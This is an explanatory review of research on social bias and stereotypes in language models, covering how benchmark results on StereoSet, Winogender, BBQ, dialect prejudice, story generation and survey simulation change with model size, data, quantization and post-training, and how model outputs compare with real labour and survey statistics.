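Some questions about people have no outcome to check a model's answer against. If a passage says only that a man and a woman attended an engineering event, nobody can tell which one is the engineer, but a model that always picks the man is relying on a stereotype. Stereotype benchmarks measure this tendency, and researchers have run them on models of many sizes. Larger models score better on some benchmarks, worse on others and about the same on the rest. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what each test counts as bias.

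### How the main tests work

StereoSet, from 2021, gives a model sentences with several possible completions. In an invented example, "The librarian is very ..." could end with "quiet", which fits a stereotype, "rowdy", which goes against it, or "triangular", which makes no sense. The stereotype score is the share of items on which the model gives the stereotyped completion a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one. The ideal is 50%. A model with no language ability would also score about 50%, so StereoSet uses the nonsense completions to check whether the model gives sensible completions a higher probability.

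Winogender, which Rudinger and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests whether a system can identify whom a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, an engineer informs a client that "she would need more time to complete the project", and "she" refers to the engineer. A second version uses "he", and the right answer is the same. If a system answers the two versions differently, the pronoun's gender must have affected the answer. The parity score is the share of pairs in which both versions get the same answer.

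BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions in 11 categories, including age, religion and race. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, illustrate its design with an example about a man and a woman at an engineering event. In the ambiguous form, the passage doesn't say who the engineer is, so "unknown" is right and "the man" follows the stereotype. In the clarified form, the passage says the woman is the engineer, so "the woman" is right and "unknown" is a mistake that Paxton and colleagues call over-abstention.

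Careful reading is enough to answer Winogender and the clarified half of BBQ, so a model that is better at reading comprehension should score higher on them, whatever stereotypes it has learned about men and engineering. StereoSet has no answers that can be found this way, so a larger model could improve on Winogender and get worse on StereoSet.

### Fewer errors, but a larger stereotyped share

*Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (Tal, Magar and Schwartz, 2022) cites the StereoSet paper's finding that larger versions of a model had higher stereotype scores. It then tests eight models from three families, the largest with 3 billion parameters, on Winogender. Within each family, larger models got more answers right and had higher parity scores, so fewer of their mistakes depended on the pronoun. But when a larger model did make a mistake, the mistake was more likely to follow the stereotype,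 such as taking "she" to be the client rather than the engineer because most engineers are men.

| Family | Errors that follow the stereotype, smallest model | Largest model | Errors that go against it, smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 17% | 41% | 3% | 0% |
| RoBERTa | 11% | 21% | 6% | 1% |
| T5 | 9% | 16% | 7% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of all the model's errors. In the rest, the model was wrong with either pronoun. Invented counts, with shares close to DeBERTa's, show how the number of errors can fall while the stereotyped share rises:

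| Invented counts | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with either pronoun | 160 | 30 |
| Wrong in the direction of the stereotype | 34 | 20 |
| Wrong in the opposite direction | 6 | 0 |
| All errors | 200 | 50 |
| Stereotyped share | 17% | 40% |

The large model makes fewer stereotyped errors, 20 instead of 34. They are a larger share of its total because better reading removed the other errors faster. Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models behave in a more biased way, but a rising share alone doesn't establish that. The number of stereotyped errors may have risen in T5, where they made up 56% of the smallest model's gender errors and 94% of the largest model's. The number rose unless total gender errors fell by more than 40%.

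Tal and colleagues also had RoBERTa and T5 models fill the blank in sentences like "___ worked as a nurse". They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after correcting for each model's preference between them when no occupation is given. On average, larger models more strongly favored the gender more common in the occupation. The occupation is the only clue to gender in these sentences, so a higher score could mean an exaggerated stereotype or better knowledge of who does which job. Telling these apart requires comparing the scores with real workforce shares.

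### The effect of size depends on the corpus

If a larger model fits its corpus more closely, the biases that grow with size should depend on what the corpus contains. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* with BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. They trained it from scratch at four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, on web text from Common Crawl, or on both. Models of different sizes were trained on the same text from each source.

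As model size increased, the models trained on Wikipedia tied occupations more strongly to one gender, while those trained on Common Crawl became more negative about social groups. Ali and colleagues measured this negativity by having the models complete phrases about some 50 groups, such as Muslims and elderly people, and using a separate program to rate the words they chose. The trends may have differed because Common Crawl was more negative about these groups, while Wikipedia used more male pronouns in articles related to occupations.

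The trend reversed once the models had a task with right answers. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned them to detect toxic comments, then counted how often the models flagged harmless sentences that mentioned each group. The differences between groups generally shrank as the models grew, whichever corpus they were pretrained on. But models of every size still associated the words "gay" and "homosexual" with toxicity. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning examples, which a larger model would not change.

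These models are tiny, and each had only 8,000 training steps. A language model rated the completions, and it may itself be biased. Still, this is one of the few experiments to vary size and corpus separately. Results for image models are similarly mixed, as in the comparison of 14 CLIP models by Birhane and others.

### When fewer biased answers mean fewer answers

A model can lower its bias rate on BBQ by answering "unknown" more often, even when the passage contains the answer. Paxton and colleagues therefore counted biased answers, correct "unknown" answers and incorrect "unknown" answers separately, averaging each over five prompt wordings. Random guessing among the three options would be right about 33% of the time.

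| Family | Accuracy of the smallest model | Accuracy of the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 49.1% (0.6 billion parameters) | 89.3% (8 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 39.4% (1 billion) | 91.9% (12 billion) |
| SmolLM2 | 32.3% (135 million) | 43.3% (1.7 billion) |

Accuracy rose with each increase in model size, but the rate of biased answers showed no simple trend. The two can diverge because a model can err by picking the stereotyped person, picking the other person, or abstaining when it shouldn't.

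The clearest evidence about abstention comes from quantization, a form of compression that stores a model's parameters less precisely. The model then needs fewer computing resources to run but keeps the same number of parameters. Paxton and colleagues applied five versions of quantization to ten models. Of the 50 compressed models, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the originals, but 20 of those 26 also abstained more often when the passage contained the answer, which the bias rate alone would not show.

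In the most extreme case, compressing the largest SmolLM2 model cut biased answers by 15.1 percentage points, while accuracy barely moved. The compressed model abstained more often both on ambiguous questions, where abstaining is correct, and on clear ones, where it is wrong. Correct abstentions rose by 11.3 points and wrong ones by 16.0. Since accuracy combines correct abstentions with correct choices of a person, those correct choices must have fallen by almost 12 points.

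One item from that model shows both the change and a problem with the scoring. An African truck driver pays with a SNAP card, which holds US food benefits, and a Hispanic truck driver pays with an exclusive credit card. The question is who has the exclusive card. The correct answer is the Hispanic driver, though it would be "can't be determined" without the payment details. The original model chose the African driver, and the compressed one answered "can't be determined". Paxton and colleagues count the original model's answer as biased, but it may just be poor reading, since the idea that an African driver holds the exclusive card hardly matches a familiar stereotype.

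This also affects the results when they removed the "unknown" option. Larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tended to choose the answer labelled anti-biased more often on negatively worded questions, and the answer labelled biased more often on other questions. If the labels work as they do for the truck drivers, larger models were favouring the stereotyped group in both cases, which is a bias towards that group rather than the traditional prejudice against it.

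The results also depend on how the prompt is worded. Only 14 of the 50 compressed models changed their rate of biased answers in the same direction under all five wordings, so a test using only one of them could easily have given the opposite result.

### People judged together or one at a time

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers disagree about the effect of model size partly because some tests ask about one group at a time and others make the model choose between groups. They put five benchmarks into both forms. In their example, a school needs a mathematics teacher. One form asks, in separate prompts, whether the school should hire Mary and whether it should hire James. The other asks which of the two it should hire. Neither form gives any reason to prefer one candidate.

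The gap between groups is measured on a scale from −1 to 1. In a direct comparison, a gap of 0.5 means the model chose one group 75% of the time and the other 25%. Gaps were usually much larger in direct comparisons than in separate judgments. In scenarios where one person would receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B chose the woman about 88% of the time, but it treated women and men alike when it judged them separately.

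Marcuzzi and colleagues calculated the correlation between the gap and the number of parameters in 12 models. The table does not account for which group the model favoured. In the last two tests, the model chooses who should receive an advantage or who is more likely to have made a toxic statement.

| Test | Gender, compared | Gender, alone | Race, compared | Race, alone | Religion, compared | Religion, alone |
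|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| RedditBias | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.49 | −0.05 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 0.20 | −0.24 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Advantages | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.69 | −0.37 |
| Toxic statements | 0.33 | −0.35 | 0.02 | −0.22 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

With 12 models, a correlation must be above roughly 0.58 to be statistically significant. Nine of the 15 correlations meet that threshold when the model compares groups, but only one of the 15 does when it judges each group alone. Most models had gaps close to zero when judging groups alone, so there was little for model size to change.

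Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that making models larger worsens bias in comparisons, but a larger gap doesn't always mean a stronger stereotype. When asked who should receive an advantage, the models favoured women, which is hard to explain as a prejudice learned from old text. Post-training seems a likelier source, although the experiment can't show this. On StereoSet and RedditBias, the models rated associations that break a stereotype as more unusual. For some items, those ratings may accurately describe the world, or at least what people write, and they don't mean the model will treat anyone differently.

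Reasoning may account for part of the trend. The prompts told models to reason step by step, and when the researchers asked for an immediate answer instead, the gaps mostly shrank. Llama 3.1 70B's gender gap on RedditBias fell from 0.75 to 0.22. Marcuzzi and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at justifying whichever option they already lean toward. When the prompt contained enough information to settle the question, step-by-step and immediate answers gave similar results.

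Marcuzzi and colleagues also added the option "prefer not to answer" and found that abstention does not reliably predict the pattern in the remaining answers. On StereoSet, the models used the option in at most 20% of gender comparisons, and the gap among their other answers changed by less than six points. On BBQ, they used it at least 80% of the time. The researchers describe the option's effect on the gap as marginal, but on BBQ the gap among the remaining answers shrank in nine of the ten models. Abstention seems to hide a strong lean in the remaining answers on some tests and to accompany a weaker lean on others.

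### Prejudice against a dialect

All of these tests name the group, which gives a model a cue to be careful. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, removed the cue. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One of their examples begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and the standard version has "I am so happy". The model reads one version and then predicts an adjective for the person who wrote it. For each adjective, the researchers calculated

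score = average of log [P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | standard version)]

If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the African American English version of a text and 1% after the other version, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model associates the word with African American English. The researchers also ran the test on unpaired tweets, since people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

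The strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive when prompts named African Americans, but all negative when prompts differed only in their use of African American English. Averaged across the models, the adjectives linked to the dialect were less favourable than those Americans chose for African Americans in any of the comparison studies, which go back to 1933.

The difference also appeared in the models' decisions. In invented trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. A defendant's grammar doesn't bear on guilt, so the extra convictions are an error whatever one's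 values, although the trials are artificial and a sensible judge would refuse to decide on such evidence.

Ten of the 12 models were different sizes of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, and the models in each family shared a design and training data. Larger models predicted African American English better and showed less prejudice when the prompt named Black people, but they showed more prejudice against the dialect. Judging by the sample sizes, the "very large" group probably contained only one model, so the top end of the trend is less certain than the rest.

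Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was also trained on human feedback. They rated the adjectives each model linked to African Americans on a scale from −2 (least favourable) to 2 (most favourable). When prompts named the group, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When prompts used African American English instead, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. They suggest this happened because developers recognise open racism, and so filter it out and train against it, whereas nobody had been checking for prejudice against a dialect.

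GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in other ways. To isolate the effect of post-training, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, applied three methods of preference training to the same base model, Llama 3 8B. The base model linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English and neutral traits to standard English, a different pattern from the one Hofmann and colleagues found. Preference training left this pattern largely in place but changed associations with named racial groups more.

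The pattern also persisted when Barnhart and colleagues changed the preference data, trained for three passes instead of one, or translated the preference data into African American English. Supervised fine-tuning before preference training made the associations even harder to shift. But they used far less post-training than commercial developers do, and general examples of helpful and harmless answers do little to teach a model to treat two dialects alike.

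Training aimed at the problem can do more. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the same ratings to both dialect versions of a tweet. The differences shrank for several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated one version at a time, but they did not shrink consistently when it rated both together. Before this training, all three models in the study had shown more bias when they compared the versions directly, as Marcuzzi and colleagues found with named groups.

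Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect made the bias worse, and they present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled the text as African American or Standard American English and had models rate the tweet, not its author. Post-training may have taught models to speak well of African Americans without teaching them anything about the name of a dialect.

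### Associations in models that pass the usual tests

By 2024, the strongest models had little room to improve on explicit tests. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" on 98% of ambiguous BBQ questions. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other post-trained models a task based on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people link groups with good or bad words. The model receives a list of words and writes one of two group labels next to each. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant words.

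In a separate test, the models made decisions. For example, a model would write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, then assign one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other a workshop on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found statistically significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes in each test, although decisions were less biased than word associations.

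Models with more parameters tended to have stronger word associations. Llama 2 Chat allows the cleanest comparison because it comes in three sizes, and its 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions tended to show more bias than the 7-billion one. Decision bias seemed unrelated to size, but that result is harder to interpret because models declined about 20% of the decision tasks and none of the word tasks.

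The word test forces an all-or-nothing choice for each word, so a slight preference can produce a perfect split, as it can with pronouns. The words in the example come from well-known psychology experiments, and a model trained on text about those experiments could be reproducing the published pattern. A small model may also look unbiased because it does the task badly and assigns labels more or less at random.

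The decision test is closer to ordinary use, but it makes the model divide two roles between two people. An employer filling one vacancy could instead ask about each applicant separately, and Marcuzzi and colleagues found much smaller gaps when they asked this way.

### Stereotypes in open-ended stories

People also ask chatbots for open-ended writing, which has no preset answer options. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) had 23 recent models write more than 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Combining 79 attributes with 36 situations gave 2,844 stories per model in each language. Three language models then recorded what else each story revealed about the character.

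The researchers looked for combinations that appeared at least twice as often as expected:

lift = P(trait | attribute given in the prompt) / P(trait)

If 4% of a model's characters were Jewish but 14% of its high-income characters were, the lift would be 3.5. These percentages are invented, but 3.5 is the lift reported for that association, which appeared in 10 of the 23 models. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom then rated whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. Le Jeune and colleagues counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

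All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. They all placed non-binary characters in the arts unusually often. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, but Anthropic's three models each had 21 to 38 harmful associations.

Model size made no detectable difference. The median was 34 for small models, 30 for medium and 33 for large. Models that people preferred in blind comparisons had slightly more harmful associations, with a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models. Harmful associations had no clear relationship with the amount of training text in each language. Many were specific to a language, and about half of the cases appeared in at most two of the ten languages.

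Le Jeune and colleagues point out that a pattern can be real and still harmful, so not every harmful association they count is an error. Their list includes low income with basic education and poor health with disability, both of which also occur in real life. Only about eight people rated each association, and most of the panel was white, so it may have missed insults that readers elsewhere would recognise. Some associations may come from a third attribute. For instance, the link between Christianity and poor education in English stories seems to reflect how models write about working-class Latin American immigrants.

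The lift threshold also makes a model's total depend partly on how often it writes about each group overall. GPT-5.4 made about 60% of its characters women, while GPT-5 Mini made about 60% of them men. Even if every secretary in GPT-5.4's stories is a woman, the lift for women can't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so the main analysis would never flag that association. It could flag the same association in GPT-5 Mini.

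Instructions changed the stories more clearly than model size did. Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt tended to reduce harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

### Separating size from data and post-training

The best evidence about the effect of parameter count alone comes from the older model families, because the models in each family were trained on the same text and without human feedback. The larger models in these families understood text better and made fewer gender errors, but they also had stronger occupational associations and more prejudice against African American English. If scale removed the false part of stereotypes, that prejudice should have decreased too. However, most of these models have no more than 3 billion parameters, and the trend could change at larger sizes, as it did on TruthfulQA.

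Recent models that differ in size usually also differ in data and post-training. Marcuzzi and colleagues limited their correlation to families with at least two sizes but still pooled models from several developers. The models in StereoTales differ even more, and companies have not published the sizes of many of them. These results show that larger models on the market are not reliably less prone to stereotypes, but they do not isolate the effect of the extra parameters.

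The kind of data clearly matters in the small BERT models, but none of these studies increased the amount of data while keeping its mix and the model's size fixed. Barnhart and colleagues directly compare results before and after post-training at 8 billion parameters, but not at any larger size. A developer could fill these gaps by training models of several sizes on one corpus, giving each the same post-training, and testing every model before and after. The developer would also need to report abstentions separately and include tests that never name the group.

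## Models' picture of social groups compared with real statistics

Most stereotype benchmarks don't compare a model's answers with real-world data, so they don't show whether a stereotype is exaggerated or accurate. In other studies, researchers had models describe thousands of invented workers or answer surveys as members of a group, then compared the results with labour statistics and real survey answers. Most of these studies found that models exaggerate the differences between groups, and none found that the exaggeration shrinks as models grow.

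### Direction, size and use

*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses labour statistics as its benchmark, and these show that women were 23% of American chefs in 2023. The stereotype that chefs are men is therefore right about the direction of the difference, since men outnumber women, but a model whose chefs are all men gets the size wrong, overstating men's share by 23 percentage points. People also use the stereotype, for example when they make the chef in a children's book a man or pass over a woman who applies for a kitchen job. Statistics can show that the direction or the size is wrong, but not that a use is wrong, although a use may rest on a wrong figure.

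Whether a model should match real statistics depends on its use. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss using language models to simulate people in research. They note that about 90% of Fortune 500 chief executives were men in 2024, so a model that made half of them women would be less accurate in a study of business leaders. Textbook writers might still prefer the even split for a school textbook.

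The comparisons with labour statistics treat a model's outputs as an estimate only when taken together, since a single story can't misstate the workforce. Even this is debatable when each prompt asks for one character. Most chefs are men, so a model that picked the likeliest gender for each chef would write only male chefs, even if its estimate of the overall proportion were accurate.

### One gender per occupation

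Van der Linden and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of people in 41 American occupations. They collected 1,000 profiles per occupation from DeepSeek and 10,000 from each of the other models, and requested each one separately so that a model couldn't balance one profile against the next. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender. GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same gender, and Gemini 89%.

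A graph of women's share in the models' profiles against their real share in the workforce is S-shaped, whereas it would be a straight diagonal line if the models had matched the workforce. The table shows points on this curve, calculated from the coefficients that van der Linden and colleagues report for all four models together.

| Women's real share of the occupation | Women's share in the profiles |
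|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 36% (median occupation) | 30% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 65% | 95% |
| 80% | 99% |

The curve exaggerates the majority's share at both ends, and it is so steep in the middle that it also turns some minorities into majorities. For example, women are 46% of doctors, but the curve gives about 62%, and three of the four models did make most doctors women.

For some occupations, the models got the majority gender wrong by more than the curve can explain. Women were 59% to 100% of the chefs in all four models' output, and 85% of Gemini's software developers were women, compared with 20% in reality. The majority was wrong in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and 20 of those had too many women. The curve's position is also less certain than its steepness. Separate fits for each model show that GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek overstated women's share at the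 median occupation by 7 to 11 points, while Gemini understated it by about 8.

The models didn't exaggerate every difference. Three of them usually gave men and women in the same occupation identical salaries, although men's median earnings were typically $7,592 a year higher than women's in the occupations with enough data.

### More women in the same order

A model can overrepresent women overall and still follow stereotypes about which occupations have more women than others. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred gender from the main character's name. Women were typically 65% to more than 80% of the characters. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in five.

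The researchers then ranked the occupations from most female to most male and compared each model's ranking with two others, one from labour statistics and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the statistics. The largest Gemma 2 model put about 81% of pairs of occupations in the same order as the labour statistics and about 86% in the same order as the ratings.

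The difference is modest, and part of it may come from the data. For example, the labour statistics put writers and authors in one category while the ratings list them separately, so only the ratings can match a model that treats them differently. Still, the result is consistent with a model that learned about jobs from people's writing, which may match popular beliefs more closely than it matches employment records.

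The surplus of women appears to be fairly new. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before developers relied heavily on post-training, made 82% of its main characters men in the same test. *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro made 1% of software engineers men, compared with 80% in the labour statistics, and 6% of chief executives, compared with 69%. But it made 95% to 100% of butchers, farmers and firefighters men.

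### What changed during OLMo 3's training

Comparing GPT-2 with recent models can't show which part of training increased the share of women, because the models differ in so many ways. Gadhia and colleagues got a closer look by testing OLMo 3 after each stage of training. They had each version write stories about a person with a given occupation and level of education, then used another model to identify the person's gender. The main test covered 15 occupations and 9,600 stories.

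In a preliminary test, for nearly all of the 84 occupations, the base model wrote about women more often than labour statistics would suggest. Each stage of post-training raised the odds that the model wrote about a woman, meaning the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning.

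If the base model wrote about women half the time, those ratios would raise the share to 70%, 73% and 76%. If it wrote about women 2% of the time, the final share would be only 6%. A model can therefore write about women more often in every occupation without much changing how the occupations rank by share of women. After all the training, carpenters and mechanics were still the workers least likely to be women.

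Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, so Gadhia and colleagues searched the fine-tuning data for a cause. Words for women, such as "she" and "mother", were only 7.7% more common than words for men. Where the data mentioned the 15 occupations, the worker was usually a man. Neither count explains the increase, but the examples could have influenced the model in a way that word counts don't capture, such as through the style of their stories.

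The change of prompt between the base model and the later versions could also explain part of the increase. The three later versions shared a prompt, but the differences between them are smaller than the margins of error. The evidence for a gradual rise through post-training is therefore weaker than it appears from the three ratios.

The base model's surplus of women needs a separate explanation. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that the base version of an earlier OLMo model closely followed the gender proportions in its pretraining data and under-represented women. Newer corpora may contain more text written by chatbots that already favoured women, which could explain the surplus, but Gadhia and colleagues did not test this.

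### Which real statistic?

A model's error depends on which real figure it is compared with. Women hold 31% of chief executive jobs in the labour statistics cited by *LLM Bias Evaluation*, but about 10% of those in the Fortune 500. A model that made 20% of its chief executives women would underrepresent them by the first figure and overrepresent them by the second. Researchers also have to match everyday job titles to official categories. Ju and colleagues used the figure for police officers when they needed one for sheriffs, and Gadhia and colleagues compared "scientist" with a category that covers all the life, physical and social sciences.

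The comparison also depends on the year and country of the statistics. Most American pharmacists used to be men, but Anthis and colleagues note that about 60% are now women, so a model that relied on older text could wrongly treat men as the majority. Van der Linden and colleagues asked for workers "in the United States", but the story prompt in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* doesn't name a country. The researchers chose to compare those stories with American data, and a reader elsewhere might reasonably expect different proportions.

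How the categories are defined matters most for race. In the profiles from van der Linden and colleagues, White workers' share was 31 percentage points too low on average and Hispanic workers' share was 17 points too high. But the official statistics can count a person as both Hispanic and White, while the models almost never gave anyone more than one label. If a model labelled a cook only as Hispanic and the statistics counted the same cook as both, the profiles would appear to be missing a White worker.

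Overlap can't explain the most extreme cases. Mistral overstated the share of biologists who are Asian by 87 percentage points, and 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic. No reasonable choice of country, year or definition would make 99% of software engineers women, either.

### Opinions that follow group labels too closely

Surveys allow a similar check on opinions. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked how each person would answer. They measured how much of the variation in the answers a group label explained, from 0% (the label doesn't help predict the answer) to 100% (it determines the answer).

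Suppose 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals agree with a statement, and the two groups are the same size. Political views then explain 4% of the variation in answers, or (0.6 − 0.5)² / (0.5 × 0.5). If a model always gives each group's most common answer, every simulated conservative agrees and every simulated liberal disagrees. The model correctly shows that conservatives agree more often, but political views explain 100% of the variation in its answers.

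The real answers came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. One question asked whether it is better for men to work and women to look after the home. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's answers, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% in the models. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political groups.

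These are the most striking examples. Across all the questions, each model's median excess was between about 3 and 14 percentage points, and small samples probably account for some of that. With around 100 simulated respondents in seven groups, a group label would appear to explain about 6% of the variation in answers even if the two were unrelated. Chance can't explain a figure of 60%, however. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also compared the differences between groups directly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's median gap between American groups was 2.3 times too large.

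Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, compared models with people's own stereotypes of the two main American political parties. They assume that a stereotype starts from a real difference and stretches it:

estimate for Republicans = Republican average + γ × (Republican average − Democratic average)

The measure γ is zero for an accurate estimate and positive for an exaggerated one. On questions from a national election survey, γ averaged 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for six models. If Democrats actually averaged 3.5 and Republicans 4.5 on a seven-point scale, estimates of the Republican average would be about 4.9 from people, 5.4 from GPT-4 and 6.2 from Gemini.

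Jeoung and colleagues take their explanation from psychology. People tend to judge a group by the traits that set it apart, even when few members have them. For example, red hair seems typical of people of Irish descent because it is at least five times as common among them as in the world as a whole, but about 90% of them don't have it. On this account, a model exaggerates by giving too much weight to the answers that best distinguish Republicans from Democrats.

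The real averages came from voters placing themselves on the scale, while the models and the human guessers placed "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party". A party's platform can be more extreme than its voters, so some of the apparent exaggeration may accurately describe the parties. That can't explain why the models exaggerated more than the human guessers, who answered the same question.

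### Differences with no real pattern behind them

A model can also produce a difference between groups where almost none exists. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed people inkblots and abstract art and asked what the images brought to mind. They then had a language model guess from the answers which group the writer belonged to, such as Republican or Democrat. Across five kinds of group, its guesses were right 46% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

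Other participants predicted what members of each group would see, and these predictions were easier to tell apart, with 57% to 79% guessed correctly. Predictions by GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model were easier still, at 71% to nearly 100%. The models' predictions also had little in common with what people actually saw. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination", to distinguish it from exaggerating a real pattern.

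Zhao and colleagues falsely told both people and models that research had found differences between the groups, so the instructions encouraged the models to invent some. The same two models that wrote the predictions also did the guessing, and they may be good at recognising their own stereotypes and bad at noticing real differences that don't fit them. In the fairest comparison, between people and models making predictions under the same instructions, the models still distinguished the groups much more sharply.

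### Why models exaggerate

One possible cause is that models pick the most likely answer. This makes a slightly more common answer the only one, as with conservatives and liberals, and it fits the occupations in which the models gave every worker the same gender. But it can't be the whole explanation, because most American chefs are men and four models wrote mostly about female chefs. Something must first have shifted those models' probabilities.

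Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested this cause by asking the models for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer. The models' overall answers became much closer to the real ones, but the exaggeration did not reliably shrink. The median excess fell from 13.6 to 5.4 points for Llama 3.3 70B on an international survey of values, but rose from 8.1 to 10.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the American survey.

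Another possible explanation is the group label in the prompt. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a label such as "Hispanic man" may lead a model to imitate text about a group instead of text by its members. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested the influence of labels in *Necessary for What?* by giving models eight of a real person's survey answers along with the demographic profile of someone chosen at random. The group differences in the models' output mostly followed the label rather than the person's actual group.

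However, a label doesn't always make a model exaggerate the differences between groups. Even with the right profile, the models in that study made groups look too similar. They kept real differences in savings and debts but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing the whole demographic identity in an ordinary prompt changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error. When Zhao and colleagues told a model "You are a Republican" and asked what it saw in an inkblot, its answers were hard to distinguish from those it gave as a Democrat. The sharp differences appeared when they asked it to predict what each group would see.

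The kind of question therefore seems to matter as much as the label, and so does the other information in the prompt. Wang and colleagues supplied earlier answers, while Chen, Zhu and Zheng supplied only a profile. Labels also can't explain the results for occupations, because those prompts never mentioned gender.

The evidence for post-training is stronger. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey. The models answered in their own words as members of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. Differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models and at least twice their real size in the post-trained versions.

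Post-training may do this partly by making a model give nearly the same answer each time. The post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' were, even though the researchers used a setting meant to make answers more varied. If every simulated Republican gives nearly the same answer, the spread within the group disappears and the gap between groups grows. As with OLMo 3's stories, the base and post-trained models needed different prompts, which may account for some of the difference.

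### Does the exaggeration shrink with size?

No study covered here shows that scale brings models' picture of social groups closer to real statistics. The table gives the closest available comparisons between model sizes within a family. The Llama models differ slightly in version as well as size, as do the post-trained OLMo models.

| Models | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
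| OLMo 3, post-trained, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Group differences as a multiple of the real ones | 2.01 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | Excess variation explained by group, American survey | 2.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | Excess variation explained by group, international survey | 3.0 points | 13.6 points |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 27 billion | Shortfall of men in stories about workers | 14.0 points | 17.2 points |

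The middle-sized Gemma 2 model, with 9 billion parameters, had the largest shortfall of the three, at 28.4 points, so that family shows no steady trend with size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on both surveys, but Anthropic hasn't published their sizes. In the table, exaggeration appears to grow a lot with size only for the Llama models, and a small model may score low just because its answers depend less on the profile.

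In the study by Wang and colleagues, models made the opposite error, portraying groups as too similar. Their errors about attitudes also persisted in larger models.

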